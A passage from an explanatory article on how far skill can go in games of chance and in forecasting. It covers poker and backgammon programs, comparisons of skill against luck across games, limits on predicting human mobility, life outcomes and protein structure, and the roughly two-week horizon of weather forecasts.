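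A program that loses little to GTO Wizard AI may still be easy to beat. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistakes. Some actions are bad and lose money even against an equilibrium opponent, like checking with the king in the three-card game. Others are fine actions at the wrong frequency, like never bluffing, and lose money only if the opponent adjusts. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark measures only the first kind. The benchmark's designers suspect that the language models would lose far more to someone who looked for patterns in their play.

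### Two limits on the edge

Equilibrium play wins less from weak opponents than it could. If Bob always folds in the three-card game, Ann's equilibrium play earns 1/3 of a chip per hand, while bluffing every time earns a whole chip. Cepheus offers a way to measure the same gap in a real game. Bowling and colleagues had it play older limit hold'em programs and compared its winnings with what the best counter-strategy to each program would earn:

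| Program | Best counter-strategy wins, bb/100 | Cepheus wins, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 27.6 | 2.6 |
| Polaris 2008 | 23.5 | 2.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 44.1 | 1.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The best counter-strategy would win 23 times as much from Hyperborean 2009 as Cepheus does. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than its predecessors, even though it was almost twice as exploitable. CFR-BR was far less exploitable than Hyperborean 2011 but did no better against Cepheus. Match results are therefore a poor guide to exploitability, even over the two million hands that each program played.

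The best counter-strategy is hard to use because it requires complete knowledge of how the opponent plays. Human opponents also change their play when they start to lose. Always bluffing against an opponent earns nothing once he starts calling every time. Brown and Sandholm wrote that Libratus mostly didn't try to exploit its opponents because of this risk, although they mention a family of cautious methods that avoids it. Libratus used its opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy and filled them with play that works against anyone. So it won 14.7 bb/100 from the specialists' mistakes while hardly trying to exploit them. A program that exploited them well might have won more.

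The other limit is how well the opponent plays. No player, however skilled, can win on average against equilibrium play when the players take turns as dealer. In limit hold'em, no program will ever beat Cepheus by more than about 0.1 bb/100. A better program could still earn more than Cepheus from weak players.

The best human limit players may also have been close to equilibrium. Polaris narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008, so the professionals were probably about as good as a program that loses 2.2 to 2.6 bb/100 to Cepheus. If edges add up across opponents, which is not guaranteed, Cepheus would beat the professionals by about 2.4 bb/100. At that rate, it would need around 170,000 hands to pass a 95% significance test, and after 10,000 hands the professionals would be ahead about a third of the time.

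The gap between programs and human specialists was probably larger in no-limit, where Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands in 2017. Players now study with programs like GTO Wizard, so today's specialists would probably lose by less. If they learned to play close to equilibrium, even a perfect program could win almost nothing from them.

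## How much skill decides in backgammon and other games of chance

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. A player can hit a lone opposing checker, sending it back to the start. Either player can offer to double the stakes with the *doubling cube*, and the opponent must accept or give up the game. Unlike in poker, both players can see everything, so all the luck comes from the dice. The best people and the best programs play so well that the dice largely decide any single game between them.

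### How programs measure an error

The result of a short match is a poor measure of skill, so backgammon programs evaluate a player's decisions instead. The *equity* of a position is the average number of points the player would win from it. A program estimates equity with a *rollout*, playing the position to the end many times with different dice. The size of an error is the equity of the best move minus the equity of the move played. If a game is worth exactly one point, 0.02 points of equity equal one percentage point of winning chance.

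*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a move from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. A later rollout showed that another move was better by nearly 0.1 points, or about five percentage points of winning chance in a one-point game.

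Luck affects rollouts too. Each game is won or lost by at least one point, so a rollout of 1,296 games, a common number, has a standard error of at least 1/√1,296 = 0.028 points. Many playing errors are smaller than that, and programs therefore also subtract the estimated luck of the dice, much as AIVAT does in poker.

The standard measure of human play is the *performance rating*, or PR, for which lower is better. According to the encyclopedia article *eXtreme Gammon*, it is the average equity lost per decision, leaving out obvious decisions, times 500. A player with a PR of 5 loses 0.01 points per decision, or half a percentage point of winning chance in a one-point game. PRs are comparable only if the same program calculates them in the same way. For example, GNU Backgammon's error rates are on average 1.4 times those of an older program, Snowie 4, which divides by a larger number of moves,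 according to *Overall rating*, a page of the GNU Backgammon manual.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon programs reached the level of the best humans in the early 1990s. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, was a neural network that started with random play and learned by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one. At the end of a game, it adjusted its estimate towards the actual result. Tesauro thinks the dice helped, because they forced the program into a wide variety of positions.

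The first version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991. The second lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and a later one lost by a single point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Robertie judged that this last version was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. The match was too short to confirm that, because its standard error was at least 0.16 points per game.

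TD-Gammon's rollouts had more influence than its match results. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by moving a checker to a valuable point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a safer move, and within a few years almost all tournament players had switched to it.

### The best humans and the best program

Masayuki Mochizuki of Japan came first in USBGF's *Giants of Backgammon* (2025), a ranking by the votes of leading players and tournament directors. He also has the lowest error rate in the Ultimate Backgammon Championship (UBC), according to Backgammon Galaxy's *UBC2026 Final* (2026). The list there ranks players by their best single event:

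| Player | Best error rate |
|---|---|
| Masayuki Mochizuki | 2.11 |
| Thomas Kristensen | 2.34 |
| Sebastian Wilkinson | 2.61 |
| Hideaki Ueda | 2.61 |
| Zdenek Zizka | 2.72 |

A player's best event overstates their usual skill. PR varies a lot from match to match because some matches contain harder decisions than others (Madsen, 2025, *Confidence intervals for PR*). The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body therefore averages PR over a player's most recent matches, going back until the match lengths total 300 points. It accepts only live, recorded matches played with a clock. Mochizuki's 2.11 wasn't a fluke, because he earned a title in 2019 for a PR below 2.25 over 300 points (*Masayuki Mochizuki*).

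The UBC tries to reward skill as well as luck by giving one point for winning each match and another for the lower error rate. The final has twelve matches, worth 24 points in all. In the 2020 final, Ueda averaged an error rate of 2.61 and still lost 14–10 to Mochizuki. Zizka won the 2025 final by the same score, with an error rate of 2.72 to Thomas Myhr's 2.78, a difference too small to show who is the better player.

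eXtreme Gammon is the strongest program in the most detailed published comparison. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes how Michael Depreli had two programs play 500 games against each other and collected every position in which the programs he was testing disagreed. Volunteers then rolled out these positions to find the best move. In the 2012 update, eXtreme Gammon's second version, at its strongest setting, made errors worth 4.2 points in total. That total covers both sides' decisions, so the program playing one side would lose about 0.004 points per game. Mochizuki's PR of 2.11 means he lost about 0.004 points per *decision*.

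The program's real error may be larger. eXtreme Gammon's play was checked against its own rollouts, so a mistake it makes in both wouldn't count. The positions came from games between programs, and people may steer into other kinds. The rollouts are also no longer much more accurate than the program. Those from the 2010 study would have scored 6.3 points of error by the 2012 standard, more than the program itself. In a newer test, Backgammon Galaxy compared rollouts by eXtreme Gammon and GNU Backgammon on 1,721 positions and found an average difference of 0.017 points. Much of that difference may not matter for choosing moves. Tesauro found that TD-Gammon often misjudged positions by 0.1 points or more but still ranked the moves correctly, because its errors were similar for similar positions.

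Match results can't replace rollouts for comparing programs this strong. The two best settings in the 2012 update differ by about 0.0024 points per game. Each game is won or lost by at least one point, so confirming a difference that small at the 95% confidence level would take at least 680,000 games.

### How often the better side wins

Backgammon servers commonly use a version of the Elo formula that takes the length of the match into account. If the better player is rated D points higher, the chance of winning a match to N points is

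P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000))

In *eXtreme Gammon*'s conversion table, a PR of 0, which is perfect play, corresponds to a rating of 2240, and a PR of 2.5 corresponds to 2162. Interpolating between them puts Mochizuki's PR of 2.11 at about 2174, or 66 points below perfect play. With that gap, a perfect player would beat him in 52% of one-point matches and 59% of 25-point matches, which last four to five hours.

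Adding up Mochizuki's errors gives a slightly larger edge. If he makes 20 non-obvious decisions per game, he loses about 0.08 points per game, so a perfect opponent would win 54% of one-point games. Both estimates are rough. freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) explains that no permanent conversion between error rates and Elo ratings can exist, because Elo ratings are only relative. But Mochizuki clearly could improve his results only a little, even though the program makes far fewer errors.

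### Putting games on one scale

*Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) compared games by how widely their players' ratings are spread. In a game of pure chance, no player is better than another, so ratings should end up nearly equal. For each game, the researchers chose the K in the Elo formula that best predicted results, then calculated the standard deviation of the ratings of players with at least 25 matches. To check the method, they replaced the results in three of the datasets with coin flips, and the standard deviation fell to less than one rating point.

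To test whether winners keep winning, the same paper used each player's average past score to predict their next result. In backgammon, a past average ten percentage points higher predicts a score about 2.1 points higher in the next match. In Go, the difference is 6.6 points.

A third approach counts the levels of skill between a beginner and the best player. The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) starts with the best player in the world, finds someone that player beats 75% of the time, then someone the second player beats 75% of the time, and so on down to a beginner. To make the games comparable, each contest should last four to five hours.

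| Game | Rating spread | Wins for a player one standard deviation better | Gain in next result per 10 points of past average | Skill levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 6.6 | 40 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 4.4 | 14 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 2.1 | 8 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 1.8 | 8 |

All three methods rank the games in the same order, except that backgammon and poker are tied in the last column. The numbers of skill levels are the least reliable because they are one expert's estimates, and he says he has real experience only with chess, backgammon and no-limit hold'em.

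Many countries restrict games that depend mostly on chance, so Duersch and colleagues wanted a standard that courts could use to identify them. They created "50%-chess" by replacing half of the results in their chess data with random ones. Its rating spread is 45. Backgammon and poker have smaller spreads, so both count as mostly chance by this standard. To match poker's spread, they had to replace about three quarters of the chess results.

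### What the scales leave out

The spread of ratings depends on the players as well as the game. Duersch and colleagues point out that if all chess players were equally good, chess would look like a game of chance. In their data, backgammon's spread is 12 for all players, 25 for those with at least 25 matches and 36 for those with at least 100. The order of the games stays mostly the same whichever players are included. In a separate study of online poker, Lambrecht found that the spread narrows at higher stakes and in faster formats.

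*Finding Noble Uncertainty, A Study of Uncertainty* criticises 50%-chess as an arbitrary benchmark because weaker players sometimes win at chess, so chess is not pure skill. The paper instead uses the same set of programs to play every game. This removes the differences between groups of human players, but the results depend on how well the programs suit each game.

None of these scales measures how far play could improve beyond the best humans. Checkers has no dice or hidden cards, yet The Gammon Press gives it 8 levels, the same as backgammon. A game can have few levels because luck decides many results or because people soon run out of things to learn.

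The results also depend on what counts as one contest. The backgammon figure of 8 levels is for 25-point matches. By the formula for match length, the best player would beat a beginner in only about 85% of one-point matches, a gap of a little over one and a half levels. Duersch and colleagues report that German courts treat the card game skat as a game of skill if a tournament repeats it at least 36 times.

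### The same edge over 1, 25 and 1,000 games

As in poker, the better player's lead outgrows the effect of luck over many games. If each game is independent and the better player's chance stays the same, the chance of winning more games than the opponent is:

| Players | 1 game | 25 games | 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player against Mochizuki, by the rating formula | 52% | 58% | 89% |
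| Online player one standard deviation better | 54% | 64% | 99% |
| Online player better than 99% against one better than 1% | 69% | 97% | over 99.9% |

For the second row, Duersch and colleagues calculate that the better player needs 89 matches to have a 75% chance of finishing ahead. A series of 89 matches between two such backgammon players therefore identifies the better one about as reliably as a single chess game does for two players one standard deviation apart.

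Although poker comes out as mostly chance, people can make a living from it by playing many tournaments, often several at once, and looking for weak opponents. In the data, the average rating gap between two poker opponents was 1.32 times the standard deviation of the ratings, compared with 0.66 in chess, where players usually meet opponents of similar strength.

Playing more games makes a small edge easier to detect but does not increase it. A perfect player with a 52% chance of beating Mochizuki in each game would still win only about 52% of 1,000 games.

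### Hidden information without cards or dice

In Stratego and Generals.io, players have to guess what the opponent is hiding. In Stratego, each player arranges an army whose ranks the opponent can't see. DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*. *Superhuman AI for Stratego* (2025) claims a "vastly superhuman" level for a program that cost only a few thousand dollars to develop.

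Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only the part of the map near their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server.

The program won 74% of its games in the longer match. If all 67 losses were bad luck, 74% is the most that any program could score against that player. If none were, a better program could win every game. The score alone can't show how many of the losses were due to luck. The shorter match is even less informative, because its result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 50% to 77%. Playing each map twice with the sides swapped would remove the luck of the starting position, but not the luck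 of guessing where the opponent's army is.

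## Why prediction accuracy has a maximum

In forecasting, *irreducible error* is the error that even the best possible forecaster would have with the given information. A forecaster's headroom is the difference between their error and that minimum.

### An event that happens 70% of the time

Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, given everything a forecaster could know beforehand. A forecaster who has to answer yes or no does best by always saying yes. They will be right 70% of the time, and no amount of skill can raise that figure.

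Forecasters can also state a probability. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time and scores

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

An expert who always says 80% scores

0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22

The expert's headroom is therefore 0.01. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

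p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and only (q − p)² depends on the forecaster.

The expert and the perfect forecaster would get the same score on a yes-or-no test, because both would always say yes. The Brier score distinguishes them, but the perfect forecaster's average lead would reach 1.96 standard errors only after about 320 independent forecasts.

The minimum of 0.21 depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose that half the events are of a kind that happens 95% of the time and half are of a kind that happens 45% of the time. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart scores about 0.15 on average. This improvement of about 0.06 is six times as much as the expert could gain by using the old information perfectly.

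### Where the remaining error comes from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide prediction error in the same way. They call the part that comes from using the available information imperfectly *learning error*. Irreducible error has several sources, and they have different remedies:

| Source of error | Example | What can reduce it |
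|---|---|---|
| Chance in the process | The decay of a radioactive atom | Nothing |
| Unmeasured causes | A neighbour who gets a child to school | Data on more causes |
| Noisy outcomes or labels | Grades from one unusual term | Measuring the outcome better |
| Small errors that grow | The path of a storm | More exact starting measurements |
| Learning error | Saying 80% instead of 70% | More skill, better methods, more past cases |

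Pure chance is often impossible to distinguish from an unmeasured cause. A coin toss looks random to anybody who can't measure how the thumb flicked the coin. Errors in the recorded outcomes, by contrast, limit the score but not the forecaster's knowledge. If 5% of the answers in the key to a yes-or-no test are wrong, a program that is always right scores only 95%.

Better measurements improve predictions less when errors grow over time. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the limits of prediction, describes chaotic systems in which tiny errors build up until long-term prediction is impossible. Weather is one such system. If an error doubles every day, halving it at the start makes the forecast last only one day longer.

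Nobody can observe irreducible error directly. Researchers have estimated it in four main ways, and each can go wrong.

### Asking many people the same question

If 45 out of 50 people say that a photo shows a cat and 5 say a dog, the photo may be ambiguous. If these shares match the chance of each answer being the official one, the best possible program labels such photos "cat" and is wrong on 10% of them. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) describes a way to estimate the lowest possible error rate by averaging the minority share over all the items. This method needs only the votes, not the photos, so it could also work for confidential medical records.

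The estimate of the lowest possible error can be too low if few people vote on each photo. If a photo splits people 70 to 30, three voters will all agree 37% of the time, and the photo will then look perfectly clear. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved that this bias is under 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 photos with about 50 votes each. The earlier proof guaranteed only that it was under 56 percentage points.

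The estimate can also be too high. The photos came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image recognition, with its classes merged into two. One program got only 0.05% of them wrong, less than the estimated minimum. No program can beat the true minimum except by luck, so the estimate was probably too high. Ushio and colleagues explain that the voters had a harder task than the people who made the collection. The makers found the pictures by searching the internet for each class and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, while the voters saw only the shrunken versions. The votes therefore partly reflected how blurry the pictures were.

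Ushio and colleagues show that the estimated minimum error can be wrong even if the votes are corrected so that, for example, 80% of the photos rated "80% cat" really are cats. If half the photos are cats, rating every photo "50% cat" meets this condition, but the estimated minimum error is then 50%. They recommend a correction that keeps the ratings in the same order, which works if the voters ranked the photos correctly.

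Researchers can also use repeated measurements to find the maximum accuracy of numerical forecasts. They often score these forecasts by *R²*, the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. It is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect forecasts. If a fifth of the variation in exam marks comes from pupils having good and bad days, no forecast of a single mark can have an R² above 0.8.

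### How predictable are people's movements?

In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues estimated that a perfect algorithm could predict people's locations up to 93% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues, Song's team used mobile phone records that showed which phone mast each of 45,000 people was near, hour by hour.

Song's group first estimated the *entropy* of each person's record, a measure of how uncertain the next location is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. At each point in the record, their program looked for the shortest sequence of locations that had not occurred before. These sequences are long if the person keeps repeating the same routine, so longer sequences mean lower entropy.

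They then converted the entropy S into a maximum accuracy P with the formula

S = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) + (1 − P) log₂(C − 1)

where C is the number of places the person visits. The formula assumes that one place has probability P and that the others share the rest equally. No other arrangement with the same P is as uncertain, so the P that solves the equation is an upper limit. With 50 places, an entropy of 0.76 bits gives a limit of 93%.

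The limit was about 93% for people who stayed near home and for people who travelled widely. Later work found several problems with it.

Most of the accuracy in predicting people's locations came from people staying where they were. Someone who is at home at 2 a.m. will probably be there at 3 a.m. too. Xu and colleagues report a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire in which taking a person's current location into account raised the accuracy of simple predictions from about 80% to over 90%. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) instead examines where people go next when they move, and estimates a limit of about 71%. A later study put it at 65%.

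**People can't reach every place in one step.** Song's group counted every place a person had ever visited as a possible next location. If a person has visited 50 places but can reach only 10 of them in the next step, an entropy of 0.76 bits limits prediction accuracy to 90% instead of 93%. Xu and colleagues report that counting only reachable places lowered some estimates of the limit by more than 30%, especially with precise locations and short time steps.

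The entropy estimates were too high. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the estimation method needs very long records to be accurate. With short records, it overestimates the entropy and therefore underestimates the maximum accuracy. In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (2019), Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues trained neural networks that beat the supposed limit. They argue that the method misses patterns linking visits that are far apart in time. The study in Côte d'Ivoire had already reached 91% accuracy with a simple model after estimating a limit of 88%.

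The 93% limit is therefore too high for predicting where people will go next, and similar estimated limits have been too low for predicting where they will be in an hour.

Even if correct, the limit applies only to forecasters who know nothing but a person's past locations. Xu and colleagues report that knowing the time and the type of place raised the estimated limits in New York and Tokyo. They also describe a study of 927 Twitter users that estimated how well a perfect algorithm could predict each user's next word. The estimated limit was 53.8% accuracy using only the user's own past tweets, and about 64% when tweets from an unlimited number of friends were added. These estimates use the same formula, so they may have similar errors.

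### Simulating a world with known rules

Another way to estimate a limit is to simulate a world and measure how much outcomes vary when everything starts out the same. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) did this for *cascades* on Twitter, in which people pass a tweet on to their followers, who pass it on to theirs.

The researchers first tried to predict how often people would share real tweets. They used 852 million tweets with links from February 2015, and only information available before each tweet appeared. The best model had an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. A model using only how widely people had shared the user's earlier tweets did almost as well as one using all the other information. The tweet's content hardly improved the predictions.

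The simulation used a network of 7 million users. Each simulated tweet had a known *reproduction number*, the average number of new people each sharer would pass it on to. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 reproduction numbers, or 8 billion in total. Cascades with the same starting user and reproduction number could differ only by chance.

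If all tweets were equally catchy, a forecaster who knew everything about the start could reach an R² of 0.93. If their reproduction numbers varied by about 15% around an average of 0.2, the limit fell to 0.60. Martin and colleagues think the limit falls because the catchiest tweets produce the largest cascades, which are also the hardest to predict. Errors in the forecaster's knowledge also lower the limit. With an average reproduction number of 0.3, it dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating the reproduction number rose from 20% to 30%.

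Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to what their model achieved on real tweets. But the limit depends heavily on how much tweets vary in catchiness, which nobody can measure directly. Their simulation also left out many features of real networks, such as groups of friends who all follow each other and people's limited attention.

The limit also applies only to forecasts made in advance. Someone who sees how a tweet does in its first hour can predict much better how widely it will spread, but that doesn't help anybody write a popular tweet.

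### Letting many teams try

If many teams use different methods and all get about the same score, the score may be close to the limit. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to test how well researchers could predict people's lives. The data came from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried parents.

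The organisers gave each team 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, mostly from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, and whether the family had been evicted, had struggled to afford basic needs, or had a main carer who was laid off or took job training. They saw the real outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. A total of 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning.

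The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average for everyone. The organisers also tried a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the same or a similar outcome at age nine. The best teams did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

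*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in how common they are. About 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, and 23% of carers had taken job training, so an R² of 0.05 improves the Brier score by about 0.003 for eviction and 0.009 for job training. Predicting no evictions would be right about 94% of the time but useless for finding the families at risk.

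The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so averaging them barely improved accuracy. Nearly all the teams made large errors on the same families, usually those whose outcomes were far from the average.

This agreement makes it unlikely that another team with the same data would have done much better. Some of the remaining error may still have been reducible, because all the teams learned from the same limited number of families and could have missed the same patterns, just as two copies of KataGo share a blind spot.

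### Why the error remained

Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 40 of the families to find out why the grade predictions had failed. They mostly chose children who had done much better or much worse than the best algorithm predicted, along with some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades. The grades run from 1 to 4, and the names are pseudonyms.

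Some causes arose after the last data the teams could use. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, against a predicted 3.15, and it recovered after his mother made him work upstairs again.

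Other causes were already present, but the survey left them out or measured them too crudely. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning and grandparents who took her in, and her grade average was 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Their relationship was far worse than that, with physical fights and calls to the police, and her average was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

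The interviews are more useful for showing what kinds of things go wrong than for measuring them. It is easy to find a plausible reason for a child's bad grades afterwards, but other children may have had similar troubles and done fine. Lundberg and colleagues also couldn't determine how much of the error was irreducible and how much was learning error. They found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

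Data on more families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Asking more questions adds variables, which reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, because fewer families share any given combination of answers. Even with only 1,000 variables, a model that includes every pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues think that predictions from long-running surveys will usually be poor for this reason, except over very short periods or when the past value of an outcome is a good guide to its future.

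Richer data might still improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models predicted people's cognitive ability and education from essays about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The participants were born in Britain in 1958, so the results may not apply to pupils today. The study also used different people and outcomes from Fragile Families, so it doesn't show that the Fragile Families teams could have done better. A direct test would be to add essays or interview transcripts to the Fragile Families task.

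Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables. She said it was too early to know which.

### Protein structure, where the ceiling moved

In protein structure prediction, a score that looked like a limit turned out to be learning error. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists tried for decades to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, then score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids are close to the right place.

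The best predictions so far can be much less accurate than the best possible ones. For the hardest proteins, which didn't resemble any with a known shape, the best teams' typical score stayed at about 40 or below for the decade up to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised the score to almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached about 87 in 2020. Across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 typically scored about 92. Scientists consider a score of around 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

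The data had contained the necessary information for years. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes, and if two amino acids touch, a change in one often comes with a change in the other. Older programs used these paired changes to guess which parts of the chain touch. AlphaFold 2 used them far better, with a neural network trained on the many thousands of protein shapes that laboratories had published. The growth of public databases also helped.

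There had always been good evidence that the limit was much higher than 40. When laboratories measure the same protein twice, they usually get nearly the same shape, so chance could account for only a small part of the error. Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s had also shown that many proteins fold back into their normal shape by themselves after chemicals unfold them, which means the sequence largely determines the shape. The accuracy of laboratory measurements is now part of the limit. Some of AlphaFold 2's worst scores in 2020 were for proteins measured with a less exact method, and some of that error may have come from the measurements.

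Nobody can run Bella's childhood twice to see how much her grades would vary. Identical twins who grow up together are the closest natural equivalent, but they also share friends, schools and family crises that no survey records. So it is much harder to tell whether an R² of 0.2 for grades is close to the limit than it was to tell that a score of 40 for proteins was far below it.

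## The time limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists know the physical laws that govern the air, so they can estimate how much of the weather is chance by simulating the same week many times from slightly different starting points. These simulations suggest that day-to-day weather can't be forecast much more than two weeks ahead. The irreducible error grows with each extra day until a forecast is no better than guessing the average for the season.

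### How a small error grows

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because instruments are imprecise and leave gaps. Errors as large as today's double in about a day. Much smaller errors grow far faster at first, and Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages:

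1. Errors grow in thunderstorms and other places where rising moist air releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations that began almost identically have completely different clouds.
2. These differences spread out from the storms as waves in the air and settle into larger patterns of wind and pressure.
3. The larger patterns drift apart, with the differences doubling about once a day, until even planet-wide patterns are unrelated.

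At that point the error is *saturated*, meaning the two simulations differ as much as two random days from the same season. In Selz and Craig's most detailed physical simulation, the starting points differed by only a thousandth of today's typical error, but the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that reducing the starting error cannot extend forecasts indefinitely when small patterns become unpredictable faster than large ones. If all errors doubled at the same speed, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by the same amount of time, with no limit.

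Suppose errors take 4 days to spread from patterns 1,000 km wide to patterns 2,000 km wide, and that each halving of the width multiplies the time by 0.63. Spreading from 500 to 1,000 km then takes 2.5 days, from 250 to 500 km takes 1.6 days, and so on. Someone who measures everything down to 1,000 km gets 4 days of warning, and measuring down to 250 km gives 8.1. Measuring ever finer detail can never give more than

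4 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 10.8 days

The factor depends on how the energy of the wind is divided among patterns of different widths. If the energy falls as k^(−p), where k is the number of waves that fit around the Earth, each halving of the width multiplies the time by 2^(−(3−p)/2). The factor is 0.63 for p = 5/3 and 0.79 for p = 7/3, the two cases Lorenz compared. For p = 3 it is 1, so the sum has no upper limit. Leung reports in *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?* that Lorenz guessed forecasts could then reach indefinitely far ahead, but didn't test this numerically.

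In the real atmosphere, p is about 3 for patterns wider than roughly 400 km and about 5/3 for narrower ones. The main objection to Lorenz's model, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it treats the air as two-dimensional but emphasises results for p = 5/3 at the scale of whole weather systems. The model also lacks the process that drives most storms outside the tropics, a criticism Lorenz later accepted. His argument explains how a limit can exist, but estimating its length takes more realistic models.

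The two-week figure is older than his paper. In 1966 a group led by Jule Charney found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolated the figure from that rate.

### How many days are left to gain

*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard modern estimate. The study used the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the globe into cells about 9 km wide. For each of six dates, the researchers ran the model ten times with starting differences as large as today's errors and ten times with differences a tenth as large. The errors stopped growing after 10 to 12 days in the first set and after 14 to 15 days in the second.

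Zhang and colleagues found that a simple equation fits the growth well:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a share of its saturated value. The term αε makes large errors grow in proportion to their size, and β is the steady contribution from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. When ε is tiny, β dominates, and reducing the starting error further hardly matters.

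For illustration, let today's starting error be 1% of the saturated value and let α be 0.7 per day, so that the error's energy doubles daily. The energy depends on the square of the wind error, so halving the wind error gains two days if β is zero. With β = 0.0006, the gains soon run out:

| Starting wind error, compared with today's | Days gained if β = 0 | Days gained if β = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
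| Half | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| A tenth | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| A hundredth | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| None | No limit | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving the error in a forecast's starting conditions would add two days to its range, and that a tenfold cut would add up to five. They expect further cuts to add only hours or even minutes. Small patterns stay unpredictable even with nearly perfect starting conditions, because errors saturate within three days in patterns under 200 km wide and within ten days in patterns under 1,000 km.

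The estimate assumes a perfect model and is based on only a few dates. A single pair of runs of an American model with 3 km cells gave similar results. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to them. Other physical simulations have put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and over 20 days within them. The average of an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, can keep some skill for about 23 days, but only for broad features of the weather. Two weeks is therefore an approximate limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day outside the tropics.

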